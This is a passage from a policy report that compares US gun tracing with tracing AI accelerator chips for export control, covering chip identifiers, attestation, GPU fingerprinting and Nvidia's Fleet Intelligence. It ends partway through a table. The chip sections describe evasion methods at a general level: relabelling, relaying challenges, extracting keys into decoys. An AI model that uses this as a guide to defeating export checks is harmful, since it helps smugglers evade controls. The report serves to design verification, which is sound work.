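Following the same countries over time gives better evidence of whether legal form matters. Nine African states had reported small-arms transfers to the UN Register before 2015. Giezendanner and colleagues found that eight more have done so since the treaty took effect, and attribute the increase to the treaty. The sample is small, and training and money may have helped as much as the legal duty did, but the result suggests that an obligation can start a habit of reporting.

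African states also provide evidence that binding treaties do not guarantee effective tracing. Most of them belong to legally binding regional small-arms treaties, such as the West African convention of 2006. Yet the regional reports that reached the UN in 2026, which cover Africa and other regions, still describe weak tracing systems and dependence on donors. Joining the Protocol does not guarantee working institutions either. *Report on 12th Session of the UNTOC Conference* (2025), from IANSA, a network of gun-control groups, records that the Dominican Republic told other governments in October 2024 that it was still working to implement the Protocol, with UN support.

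Making the ITI binding also wouldn't recover lost records. In 30 percent of the traces that Conflict Armament Research attempted, the records had been thrown away, had reportedly expired, or were unobtainable because the company or state that held them no longer existed. Of the 2,578 weapons whose age it could establish, 71 percent were more than 20 years old, so their export records could have lapsed legally even under a binding ITI. A treaty with the same wording would also let states refuse trace requests on the same grounds and set no deadline for responding.

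Conflict Armament Research considers lack of cooperation the greatest obstacle, ahead of problems with marks and records. But when states ask the UN for help, it is most often with marking, record-keeping and tracing, which suggests that they lack capacity. The UN's data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it sometimes groups unable and unwilling states together, as in the finding that 54 percent of states "either do not collect diversion data or keep it confidential". The seven European states with near-perfect response rates don't help much either, because they tend to have money, good archives and binding regional rules all at once.

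A proper test would compare how often the same government answered tracing requests before and after it accepted a legal duty, counting only requests for which it still had the records. Nobody can do this yet, because only 22 countries report any tracing data. Legal form probably matters somewhat for reporting but little for tracing, because under a binding instrument the records would still be missing and governments would still be allowed to refuse requests. The United States is evidence against a larger effect on tracing, since it did more than any other country to prevent a treaty, yet it traces hundreds of thousands of guns a year, some of them for foreign police.

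## How does the United States trace hundreds of thousands of guns a year?

The National Tracing Center in Martinsburg, West Virginia, traces guns by asking the companies that made and sold them, one after another. It is part of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and is the only office in the country that traces guns for police. The center received 654,879 requests in the year to September 2025, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. It identifies a buyer in roughly three-quarters of cases without a national list of gun owners, which Congress has forbidden.

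### From the crime scene to the first buyer

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers and importers to mark every gun. Licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers must also record every gun they receive or pass on. Each record lists the gun's maker, model, serial number, type and calibre, along with the date and the other party to the transaction. When a dealer sells to a member of the public, the dealer also keeps a federal form, Form 4473, with the buyer's name on it.

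ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. Police who have recovered a gun in a criminal investigation send its details to the center, usually through a website called eTrace.
2. The center's staff check the description against reference tables. About 30 percent of guns arrive misidentified, but staff can correct most of these errors.
3. Staff look for the gun in records that ATF already has, such as earlier traces, theft reports and dealers' reports of multiple handgun sales. A match can save them the remaining steps.
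4. If they find no match, they ask the manufacturer or importer, which looks up the serial number and names the company it sold the gun to, often a wholesaler.
5. The wholesaler names the dealer.
6. The dealer finds the Form 4473, and the center sends the buyer's name to the police.

The 30 percent error rate is consistent with Nicolin and colleagues' rough estimate for international requests. But the American center has an advantage over a foreign ministry because its staff check descriptions all day and have the reference tables at hand.

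A successful trace involves 3.5 licensed companies on average, according to ATF (2025). Since 1994, U.S. law has given each company 24 hours to answer a trace request, while the International Tracing Instrument has no such deadline. If a U.S. company fails to comply, ATF can demand its records for the past three years and then new ones every month. As of January 2023, ATF had not needed to do this since 2002.

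| Record | Who holds it | What it tells the center |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing or import record, and record of the first sale | Manufacturer or importer | Which company received the gun |
| Wholesaler's record | Wholesaler | Which dealer received it |
| Form 4473 | Dealer | Who bought it |
| Any of these, after the company closes | ATF | The same facts, if staff can find the page |
| Report of two or more handguns sold to one buyer within five business days | ATF | Buyer and dealer at once, though ATF normally deletes the buyer's name after two years |
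| Sale between two private people | Usually nobody | Nothing |

In an emergency, a trace can take a few hours. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun behind. The trace gave investigators the name of a man they had not known about, and ATF (2026) reports that police arrested him within hours.

### Why private sales are invisible

Only licensed businesses have to keep these records. If the first buyer sells the gun to a neighbour, federal law does not require either of them to write anything down. The police get the first buyer's name and have to ask him what he did with the gun.

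Sometimes a gun returns to the licensed trade, such as when its owner sells it to a pawnbroker. The pawnbroker records the gun and its next buyer, but the center is unlikely to learn this, because its inquiries start at the factory and stop at the first private owner. In 2000 ATF began to fill this gap by requiring certain dealers to report the used guns they took in, without anyone's name. The rule applied to dealers that had sold at least 25 guns traced in the previous year, counting only guns that police recovered within three years of sale. By the end of 2021, dealers had reported 10.6 million used guns, and the reports had helped complete 190,598 traces, or 2.5 percent of the total. *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026), by the gun-control group Everytown, cites an internal email in which ATF suspended the program indefinitely in May 2025.

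A first buyer's name is still a useful lead because many guns reach criminals quickly. Among guns that the center traced to a buyer in 2017–2021, the median time between the last known purchase and recovery by police was about three and a half years (1,293 days), and for roughly a quarter it was less than one year.

### What Congress forbids

In 1978 ATF tried to make dealers report most of their sales every quarter. According to The Trace (2016), a news site that covers guns, the National Rifle Association and other groups denounced the plan and lobbied to stop it. Starting in fiscal 1979, Congress barred ATF from spending money to consolidate or centralize dealers' records, and it made the ban permanent in fiscal 2012. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 prohibits any system for registering guns, gun owners or gun sales. Since 2003 Congress has also restricted trace data to law enforcement,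 which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the system works.

The center therefore leaves records with companies that are still in business. Many large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers have joined NTC Connect, a free service that lets the center search a company's electronic sales records, but only by serial number. ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) says that the data stays with the company. A newer service, FFL DIRECT, is meant to let a company's computers answer trace requests automatically.

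Congress does allow a central register for one class of weapons. The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires owners to register machine guns, silencers and a few other items with the federal government. ATF processed registrations for 5.8 million such items in fiscal 2025, so the main obstacle to a central register of ordinary guns seems to be the law rather than the workload.

### The files of closed dealers

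A licensed business that closes without a successor must send its records to the center within 30 days. Staff put barcodes on the files, sort the pages and scan them. By June 2025 the center had about 1.3 billion images and was receiving roughly 6.8 million more records a month, according to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). When Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, asked for figures in 2020, ATF replied that 397 million images had come from microfilm and microfiche, the format it used for files received before 2006. An image generally shows a page rather than a single gun, so the total is a poor measure of how many guns the files cover.

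The scans are images without searchable text, and ATF does not run character-recognition software on them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements*, staff retrieve images manually by the dealer's licence number, the gun's serial number and other descriptors, but cannot search electronically for a person's name. If a wholesaler says it shipped a pistol to a shop that has since closed, someone in Martinsburg presumably opens that shop's files and pages through them to find the serial number.

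This is slow, but tracing depends on it. ATF reported in January 2025 that the center used records from closed dealers to complete 46 percent of the nearly 1.3 million requests it received in 2022 and 2023. Paper records have also tended to arrive faster than staff can scan them. In 2021 the center received 65 million pages and processed 46 million, leaving a backlog of 47 million. WTHR's *Tracing firearms*, a report by an Indiana television station, says the center had so much paper that a floor was in danger of collapsing, and that it moved some of the paper into shipping containers outside.

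### How many traces succeed, and how fast?

| Measure | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trace requests received | 654,879 | Fiscal 2025 |
| Traces that identified a buyer | 477,401 | Fiscal 2025 |
| Target for urgent requests | 24 hours | 2025 |
| Target for routine requests | 7 days | 2025 |
| Average processing time | 9.3 days | 2025 |
| Images of closed dealers' records | About 1.3 billion | June 2025 |
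| Countries with police agencies that use eTrace | 52 | December 2025 |
| Staff of ATF as a whole | 4,784 | Fiscal 2025 |
| Budget of ATF as a whole | About $1.6 billion | Fiscal 2025 |

The first two rows give a success rate of 73 percent for fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2024 rate was either about the same or slightly higher, depending on which ATF total is used. ATF reports 464,325 successes in 614,995 traces for that year, or 75.5 percent, but elsewhere it puts the 2024 workload at nearly 640,000 requests, which would make the rate about 73 percent. ATF may count duplicate requests in only one of these totals.

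Urgent requests, such as those after a mass shooting, make up about 1 percent of the total. CBS News reports that the center usually answers them within hours or minutes, but that some police agencies wait weeks or months for routine results. Most of the delay probably comes from the volume of requests and from searching closed dealers' files by hand. Even if each of the 3.5 companies in an average trace took its full 24 hours, that would account for only 3.5 of the 9.3 days.

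The annual figures combine the center's staff and budget with the rest of ATF's, so they don't show what a trace costs. The fact sheet gives the number of countries that use eTrace but not how many requests they send. Between 2000 and 2021, the center dealt with police in 84 foreign countries.

### Why traces fail

ATF has published counts for four reasons why the center sets a request aside at the start. These are the figures for 2021, when it received 564,229 requests:

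| Reason | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid or inadequate description of the gun | 48,164 | 8.5% |
| Duplicate of another request | 20,817 | 3.7% |
| Gun made before the 1968 law | 18,288 | 3.2% |
| Police stopped the trace | 1,333 | 0.2% |
| Total | 88,602 | 15.7% |

In 2000, 14.4 percent of trace requests had bad descriptions of the gun, and ATF credits part of the improvement since then to the training it gives police. Requests for guns with obliterated serial numbers, and for homemade guns that never had one, are presumably also counted as bad descriptions.

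ATF calls the other 84.3 percent of requests "completed", which means only that staff confirmed the gun's manufacturer or importer. In fiscal 2021 the center identified a buyer in 75 percent of traces. Although the two figures cover slightly different periods, they suggest that staff confirm the manufacturer or importer but fail to identify a buyer in about one trace in ten.

Little of this is due to dealers legally discarding old paperwork, which they could do after 20 years until the rules changed in 2022. Legally discarded records stopped only 1,349 traces, or 0.26 percent, in fiscal 2021. Missing or incorrect entries are a likelier cause. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections of gun businesses in fiscal 2025. It found no violations in more than half, but in the rest it found 40,763 failures to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns coming in and going out, the most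 common violation on its list.

### Is the store of old files already a registry?

Gun-rights groups say the files ATF holds from closed dealers are a gun registry. Johnston (2022), in *ATF’s Illegal Gun Owner Registry*, argued for Gun Owners of America that they form a digital, searchable and centralized register of guns and their owners, which federal law prohibits. The group fears that a government could use such a list to confiscate guns. According to *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun* (2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall, ATF told Representative Michael Cloud in July 2026 that it had more than 1.4 billion records. Cloud and 50 other members of Congress have since questioned whether this is legal. Their letter calls for an independent investigation and the destruction of any records ATF holds illegally.

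Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) came to a different conclusion about these files in 2016. They examined four of the 16 ATF data systems that contained information on gun buyers and found that the image store complied with the law but two other systems did not. One still held records from closed dealers that ATF should have deleted, according to the news report *ATF not fully compliant deleting FFL records* (2016). In the other, ATF had kept more than 10,000 names from multiple-sale reports beyond its own two-year limit. The breaches were small compared with the size of the image store, but ATF did not finish correcting them until the audit, as *GAO Report Says ATF Recordkeeping Broke Law*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, acknowledges.

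The audit is ten years old, and software has changed a lot since. AmmoLand's *AI Could Turn ATF’s 4473 Stockpile Into the Gun Registry Congress Banned* (2026) summarizes a paper by Del Schlangen of the Firearms Research Center, who argues that AI models can now read names and serial numbers from scanned forms, so disabling text search would no longer keep the files from being searched. Schlangen seems right about the technology, and a future administration could probably build an index of names from the existing scans without collecting new records. But the argument doesn't show that ATF has done so. The index would also be an incomplete registry, since it would leave out every shop still in business and every private sale.

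Everytown calls the fear of a registry "wholly unfounded". *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), published on a website that Everytown runs, cites ATF's director, Robert Cekada, who told the Senate that the records are not searchable by name and that ATF does not organize them as a registry. This is true of the files from closed dealers, but ATF explains that police can search eTrace by the names of people involved in past traces. A buyer can therefore become searchable by name once police have recovered and traced the gun.

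A proper database would make tracing faster, because a tracer could type in a serial number and see the buyer at once, without contacting several companies or paging through scans. In principle, the database could allow searches only by serial number, as NTC Connect does. But someone would first have to turn the scans into text, and after that a small change to the software would allow searches by name. Opponents therefore have some reason to resist even a database limited to serial numbers. A search of a central database can also fail. After a gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County in January 2023, a search for the recovered gun in California's own system returned no results, and ATF's trace identified him.

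In May 2026 ATF proposed to ease the dispute by destroying closed dealers' files 20 or 30 years after receiving them. Working dealers, who must now keep their sales records until they close, could discard them after the same period. ATF points out that 89 percent of successful traces in fiscal 2024 used records less than 20 years old. It estimates that 49,920 of that year's successful traces would have failed under a 20-year limit, and 29,377 under a 30-year limit. Everytown objects that ATF would accept these failures in exchange for savings to dealers that ATF never calculated.

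Nearly all the loss would come from the closed dealers' files, which supplied 48,319 of the old records used in 2024. If ATF kept those files and let only working dealers discard old paperwork, few of the traces that succeed today would fail. ATF's estimate is probably too high for the first years, because it counts records by the age of the sale, while the 20 years would run from the day the center received the file. A form from 1995, sent in by a shop that closed in 2015, would be kept until 2035. Everytown argues that the true number is higher, at more than 67,000 guns a year, but it applies the share of old guns among successful traces to all requests, including those that failed.

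### What carries over to chips

The American system is good evidence that scattered company records can support large numbers of traces. It works because every seller needs a licence, records the same few facts about each gun, must answer trace requests within a day, and must hand over its files when it closes. Almost half of traces depend on the files of closed sellers, and the rule that preserves them would matter at least as much for chips sold through short-lived shell companies. A system like NTC Connect could also reassure chip makers, since it lets an agency look up one item without seeing the whole customer list.

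But a trace starts only when police recover a gun. Suppose a dealer sells 50 pistols without any paperwork and leaves them in its book as unsold stock. The center has no reason to contact the dealer until police recover one of them. The trace then leads to the shop, where investigators may discover that the other 49 are missing. Dealers must report thefts and losses within 48 hours, but a dishonest dealer won't report its own sales as losses. An inspector could compare the stock on the shelves with the book, but ATF made only 8,472 inspections in fiscal 2025, about one for every 15 licensees.

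Wholesalers and dealers already keep lists of the serial numbers needed for reconciliation. The center looks up these records one gun at a time, after a crime. The ban on centralizing dealers' records would probably stop ATF from collecting both lists to compare them, but it applies only to guns, so it would not prevent a government from requiring the comparison for chips.

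## What identifies an individual AI chip, and how far can it be trusted?

An AI accelerator has several identifying numbers, and recent models also have a secret key that the chip can use to prove its identity. Honest record-holders can compare their lists using the numbers alone. Only the key gives much protection against someone trying to deceive them, and it can't prove where the chip is.

### From the printed label to the secret key

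The weakest identifier is the serial number on the printed label, which a customs officer can read with the power off. It is the closest equivalent to the mark on a gun, but an accelerator works without its label, and criminal cases have involved swapped labels. The accelerator's label is also inside the server, so an officer who doesn't open the case sees only the server's number.

Manufacturers usually also write a serial number into a small memory on the accelerator's board. On Nvidia's data-center products, this number should match the printed one, so a mismatch is a good reason to investigate. But the memory is rewritable, so a match doesn't prove much.

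The driver, the software through which a server controls its GPUs, reports another identifier. Nvidia calls it the UUID, a long string of letters and digits that is different for every GPU and isn't printed on any label. Monitoring tools collect it automatically, so an operator can list thousands of accelerators in minutes without opening a server. But the operator also controls the software, so anyone relying on a list of UUIDs has to trust the operator, much as an arms inspector would have to trust a depot guard who read out serial numbers over the telephone.

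The number the chip maker fuses into the die is more permanent, since nobody can simply overwrite it later. But an inspector can read it only through software, which could be altered to report a different number.

The strongest identifier is the device identity key. Nvidia says it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host server. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the matching public key to that chip. To check the chip's identity, a verifier has the chip sign something with the private key rather than reading the key itself.

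| Identifier | Who assigns it | Who can read it | Power or network needed? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Module or server maker | Anyone who can see it | Neither | Someone attached this label |
| Serial number in board memory | Module maker | Anyone with software access to the server | Power | The memory contains this number |
| Identifier reported by the driver | Chip maker | The operator, and anyone the operator lets in | Power, plus a network for remote reading | The server's software reported this number |
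| Number fused into the die | Chip maker | Software with enough access, often the maker's own tools | Power | The die has this number, if the software is honest |
| Device identity key with certificate | Chip maker | Nobody, but a verifier can test it | Power, plus a network for remote checks | Something that holds this chip's key answered just now |

A chip registry would need to record more than one identifier for each accelerator, because a customs officer sees a label, the data center's software lists UUIDs, and a cryptographic check may return something else. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which documents what its verification software reports, includes the GPU's UUID in version 1.0 but lists a "Universal Entity Id" and no UUID in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Three accurate lists of the same 500 accelerators could therefore have no number in common. The maker is best placed to link the identifiers,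 most easily before the accelerator leaves the factory.

### Which accelerator is in which server?

A shipping document may list only server or rack numbers. To link those to accelerators, the registry needs a parent-child table, in which each row records that one object (the child) sat inside another (the parent) between two dates. In this invented example, a technician replaces a failed accelerator:

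| Parent | Child | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack R-07 | Server S-4410 | 2 March | |
| Server S-4410 | Accelerator 1001 | 2 March | 14 August |
| Server S-4410 | Accelerator 2077 | 15 August | |
| Repair depot D-3 | Accelerator 1001 | 20 August | |

If an inspector opens server S-4410 in September and finds accelerator 2077, the table shows that the change was a recorded repair. It also shows that 1001 was in transit for six days, so someone would look into that period if it never reached the depot. If two rows put 1001 in different servers on the same day, there must be a mistake or a fake, because an accelerator can be in only one place at a time.

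The table is accurate only if technicians record every repair, and people forget. A verifier could perhaps use the hardware to check part of it, such as whether eight GPUs share a server as listed, because the report that *GPU Claims* describes has an optional field for the GPU's connections to the switches that join it to its neighbours. Other parts can have provable identities too. For the ConnectX-8 network adapter, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a certificate that the factory stores in write-protected memory. Checking a whole rack this way is harder. The program of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on secure computing, includes a talk on how Nvidia handles "the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs, and NVSwitches" in a Vera Rubin rack as one system.

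### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is the procedure in which a chip gives a verifier a signed answer that proves its identity and the state of its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. A user of Nvidia's developer forum outlines it for the Hopper generation in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and *GPU Claims* lists the individual checks. Together they give this sequence:

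1. The verifier generates a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the server as a challenge.
2. The server's driver passes the nonce to the GPU.
3. The GPU takes measurements of its firmware and configuration and signs them, together with the nonce, using a key that only this GPU should have.
4. The verifier fetches the GPU's certificate and checks who signed it, who certified that signer, and so on up to Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier already trusts. It also checks that no certificate in the chain has expired and asks an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
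5. The verifier uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and confirms that the signed nonce is the one it sent.
6. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver.

The signature in step 3 depends on everything the chip signs:

signature = Sign(private key, nonce + measurements)

Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but there is no known way to produce it in a reasonable time without the private key. If the nonce or any measurement changes, the old signature fails the check.

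Suppose an exporter ships accelerator 1001 to a data center in Malaysia, where the operator sells it and puts an older one in its place. The operator copies 1001's serial number onto the replacement's label and into its memory, and alters the driver to report 1001's UUID. The exporter's, importer's and data center's lists all still agree. When the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, the replacement can sign it with its own key, but the certificate for that key identifies a different chip. If the replacement is too old to have a key, it can't sign at all. Sending an answer saved from 1001 before the sale would also fail, because that answer contains an old nonce.

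A chip has to reveal its serial number to use it, and anyone who sees the number can repeat it. When a chip identifies itself with a cryptographic key instead, it reveals only a signature that is valid for one challenge, so a copied serial number is useless for passing the check.

### What a correct answer leaves open

The procedure assumes that the key has never left the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, doubt that this assumption is safe when the chip's owner has a good laboratory. They cite Nvidia's own white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, to show that the company did not design its confidential-computing system, which includes attestation, to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Someone who extracted a key could put it in a decoy that answers correctly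 while the real accelerator is used elsewhere. Nvidia can revoke the certificate, but only after someone notices that the key has been extracted.

How much key extraction matters depends on the effort it takes per chip. If every accelerator has a different key, a state that wanted to hide 5,000 of them would need 5,000 successful extractions, and some attempts would presumably ruin the chip. That may be too much work for a smuggler, who can more easily not respond to the challenge, but perhaps not for a government evading an arms-control agreement.

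An operator could also relay the challenge. A server in the declared data center receives the nonce and forwards it to the real accelerator in another country, which signs it. Every check passes, because the signature proves which chip answered but not where it was. The usual remedy is to time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the verifier. Timing replies to servers in several places can narrow down the location. This works against a relay because the detour adds delay, but not against a decoy with an extracted key, which can answer from the declared data center itself.

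A chip cannot respond to a verifier when it is switched off. From outside, a chip that is in a warehouse, awaiting repair, or idle for lack of electricity looks the same as one running in a smuggler's data center that blocks the verifier. A registry would need rules on how long a chip may go without responding before somebody visits. The visitor would have to start with the printed label, which is the least trustworthy identifier but the only one that works without power.

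Attestation can also fail when no one has tampered with the chip. An Nvidia advisory describes a repair for certain Hopper GPUs that permanently disables faulty memory channels. The repaired GPU works normally, but the repair changes its measurements, so it fails attestation with some driver versions. An inspector who treated every failure as tampering would wrongly accuse people with repaired GPUs.

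Outsiders also depend heavily on the maker. Intel sells its own verification service, but for Nvidia GPUs that service forwards the evidence to Nvidia's online service, and Intel warns that it returns no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the Hopper system works from scattered sources, because Nvidia publishes no full specification. A foreign government that joined a registry would have to trust an American company's certificates, its reference values and, in many cases, the results from its online service.

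### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring system for data-center GPUs, already sends attestation results to a central service, though Nvidia built it to help customers look after their hardware. A technical post by Nvidia from May 2026, when the system became generally available, describes how it works.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It reads data such as temperature, power use and memory errors and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see all its GPUs on a dashboard, grouped by site. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save sample output to their own disks to see what the agent collects. The agent can't change the server's settings.

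The agent also requests attestation, daily or on demand. It collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The customer can download a report that lists its GPUs and their current status, similar to the end-site list needed for reconciliation.

Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of data-center GPU, but attests only two of them:

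| Generation | Monitoring | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (such as H100 and H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (such as B200 and B300) | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The gap for Hopper seems to be in the service rather than in the chips. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the single-GPU procedure as identical for Hopper and Blackwell, so a Hopper owner can run the check with Nvidia's separate software tools. But nobody has tested the fleet report's identifiers for Hopper GPUs against a key.

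The May post presents all this as a way to save money and catch faults, and doesn't mention smuggling. By November Nvidia had another use for it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relying on a Bloomberg report, says that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let neoclouds verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them.

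In the same announcement, Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the number was growing. A month earlier, a spokesperson had told Tom's Hardware that "tens of millions" of GPUs were in service in approved countries. If that means at least 20 million, Fleet Intelligence covers half a percent of them or less, though the spokesperson's figure may include kinds of GPU that the system was never meant for.

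Nvidia's new requirement is company policy, unlike the Chip Security Act, a bill that would put location checks into law. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for noncompliance. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that there is no start date or explanation of how auditors will establish location. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier version of the software estimated location from network delays. Tom's Hardware also reported, before the new announcement, that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

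Sellers may not resist installing Fleet Intelligence much. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He complains that US rules already add a new layer of compliance for vetted customers, but says his company will gladly promise to install the tool if that helps get its sales approved.

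The more serious limitation is that the agent reports only on servers where somebody has installed it. A neocloud that received 1,000 accelerators and sold 100 of them could enrol the other 900 and pass every daily check. Nvidia or BIS would detect the fraud only by comparing the enrolled accelerators with the list of those shipped.

Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently defended his dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US and Singapore are investigating over suspected diversion and that denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware, he said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Inspectors who only counted the GPUs could have missed a substitution, as the officers did with the 500 rifles. The inspection is much stronger evidence if they also read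 the identifiers and checked them against the sales records.

### AMD, Google and Huawei

The management software for AMD's and Huawei's accelerators also reports serial numbers, so their customers can compile the same kind of inventory as Nvidia's customers can. These inventories have the same weakness, because the operator controls the software. AMD's server processors have supported attestation for years, but that proves the identity of the main processor, not of the accelerators beside it.

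Google has mostly kept its accelerators, called TPUs, in its own data centers and rented out access to them. It also fits its servers with a security chip called Titan that gives each machine a cryptographic identity. For TPUs that never leave its buildings, Google is the maker, the owner and the operator of the end site, so it could fill in all the lists itself. This is convenient, but it leaves no independent list to compare them with.

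The industry has begun to agree on common methods. The Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-center designs, has a specification for device identity certificates, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia. It allows organizations other than the chip maker to issue certificates for a key inside a device. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 adapter already has spare slots for customers' own certificates. A registry could conceivably use such a slot to add its own certificate to each accelerator, so a verifier would not have to rely on the maker's alone. The specification doesn't show that AMD's or Google's current accelerators can do this.

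None of the contributors is from Huawei. That matters little for US export controls, but it would matter a lot for an international agreement on computing power. A registry that could verify Nvidia's chips but had to rely on Huawei's claims about its own chips would give China an advantage.

### Recognizing a chip by its flaws

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips without keys. No two GPUs of the same model come out of the factory exactly alike, and a program can measure the differences. Earlier researchers treated this kind of identification as a threat to privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), for example, used small speed differences between the parts of a graphics processor to distinguish otherwise identical devices through a web browser.

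The new method uses a program that makes a GPU's many parallel processing units race to read and increase a single counter. The value each unit reads shows its place in the order of arrival. Tiny physical differences affect that order, so the list of values from many rounds serves as a fingerprint.

A single fingerprint would be no better than a serial number, because an owner could record it and send it again. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits first, so that different seeds give different fingerprints. Before sale, someone would run the program on each GPU with many seeds and store the results. Later the verifier would send an unused one of those seeds, which would serve the same purpose as the nonce in attestation, and compare the answer with the stored result.

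Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and two as later checks, and matched each check to the closest stored fingerprint. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5 percent). Using the better match from two runs, they identified every GPU correctly (interval, 98.5 to 100 percent).

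These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 GPUs is a very small test. The interval for paired runs still allows an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 15,000 wrong answers per million checks. Picking one GPU out of millions would also be harder than picking one out of 24, because more of them would have similar fingerprints. A registry could often avoid that problem, because the data center would claim that a GPU was, for example, number 1001, and the verifier would only need to compare it with the record for 1001.

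The study also doesn't show whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. Tee and Happel list all of these as open questions and say it would take repeated adversarial testing to learn whether an owner could simulate a GPU or run the program faster than expected.

Timing is a particular difficulty because a run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal delays that reveal a chip's location. A variation of just 1 percent in the running time, or 29 milliseconds, would be long enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel about 2,900 kilometres and back. The program would need to be much faster, or extremely consistent in its running time, to distinguish Malaysia from southern China. It might be useful sooner as a supplement to the key, to check whether the chip that signs is still the one that left the factory.

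### The B300s that appeared in China

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava showed how much outsiders can learn from the identifiers that drivers report. Its researchers scanned the open internet four times between March and May for servers that exposed DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool. They found more than 2,000, belonging to nearly 300 organizations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers listed over 12,000 GPUs by exact model and UUID, and none required a password.

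On 22 October Lava said 32 of the GPUs it had found were B300s on internet addresses geolocated to China. The B300 belongs to the Blackwell Ultra generation, and selling it to China requires a US export licence. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the 32 were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs on Chinese addresses, including 374 from the Blackwell family. Help Net Security reports only 1,967 GPUs for China in the spring scans, so the larger figure probably comes from a later or wider search. Other news reports tied the B300s' addresses to state-owned China Telecom, which Lava's post does not name.

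Lava cautioned that an address that appears to be in China may belong to a proxy or tunnel, with the hardware somewhere else, and that the finding does not establish that anyone broke export law. The UUIDs were also unsigned and came from an ordinary web page that the server's operator controls, so in principle the operator could have made them up. But there is no obvious motive for doing so, and most of the Blackwell GPUs appeared in groups of eight, as they would in real servers.

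Nvidia did not deny the finding. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* calls smuggling "a nonfactor" and puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. But court cases cover only diversion that somebody caught, so the figure is a poor guide to the total.

If Nvidia or a registry had linked each of the 32 UUIDs to a board, a server and a buyer, an investigator could look them up and learn which company last had the GPUs lawfully, as ATF does with a pistol. Neither The Vanguard USA nor Tom's Hardware mentions that anyone has done this. Like a gun trace, the lookup would start from a lucky discovery. Lava saw these GPUs because their operators had left a monitoring page open to the internet, and operators who have read the news can now close such pages.

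## What happens when marks are removed, copied or swapped?

Someone who wants to hide a gun or a chip from record-keepers can remove its mark, copy the mark onto a second object, or swap the marks of two objects. Removal leaves a gap in the records, and copying can leave the same number in two places. After a swap, the lists still agree. American prosecutors allege that brokers used relabelled dummy servers to hide the diversion of AI servers worth at least $510 million.

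Take accelerator 1001 again, which the operator of a data center in Malaysia sells to a smuggler. The trail depends on what the operator does with the mark:

| Fraud | Mark on the diverted accelerator | Mark on what stays in Malaysia | What the lists show |
|---|---|---|---|
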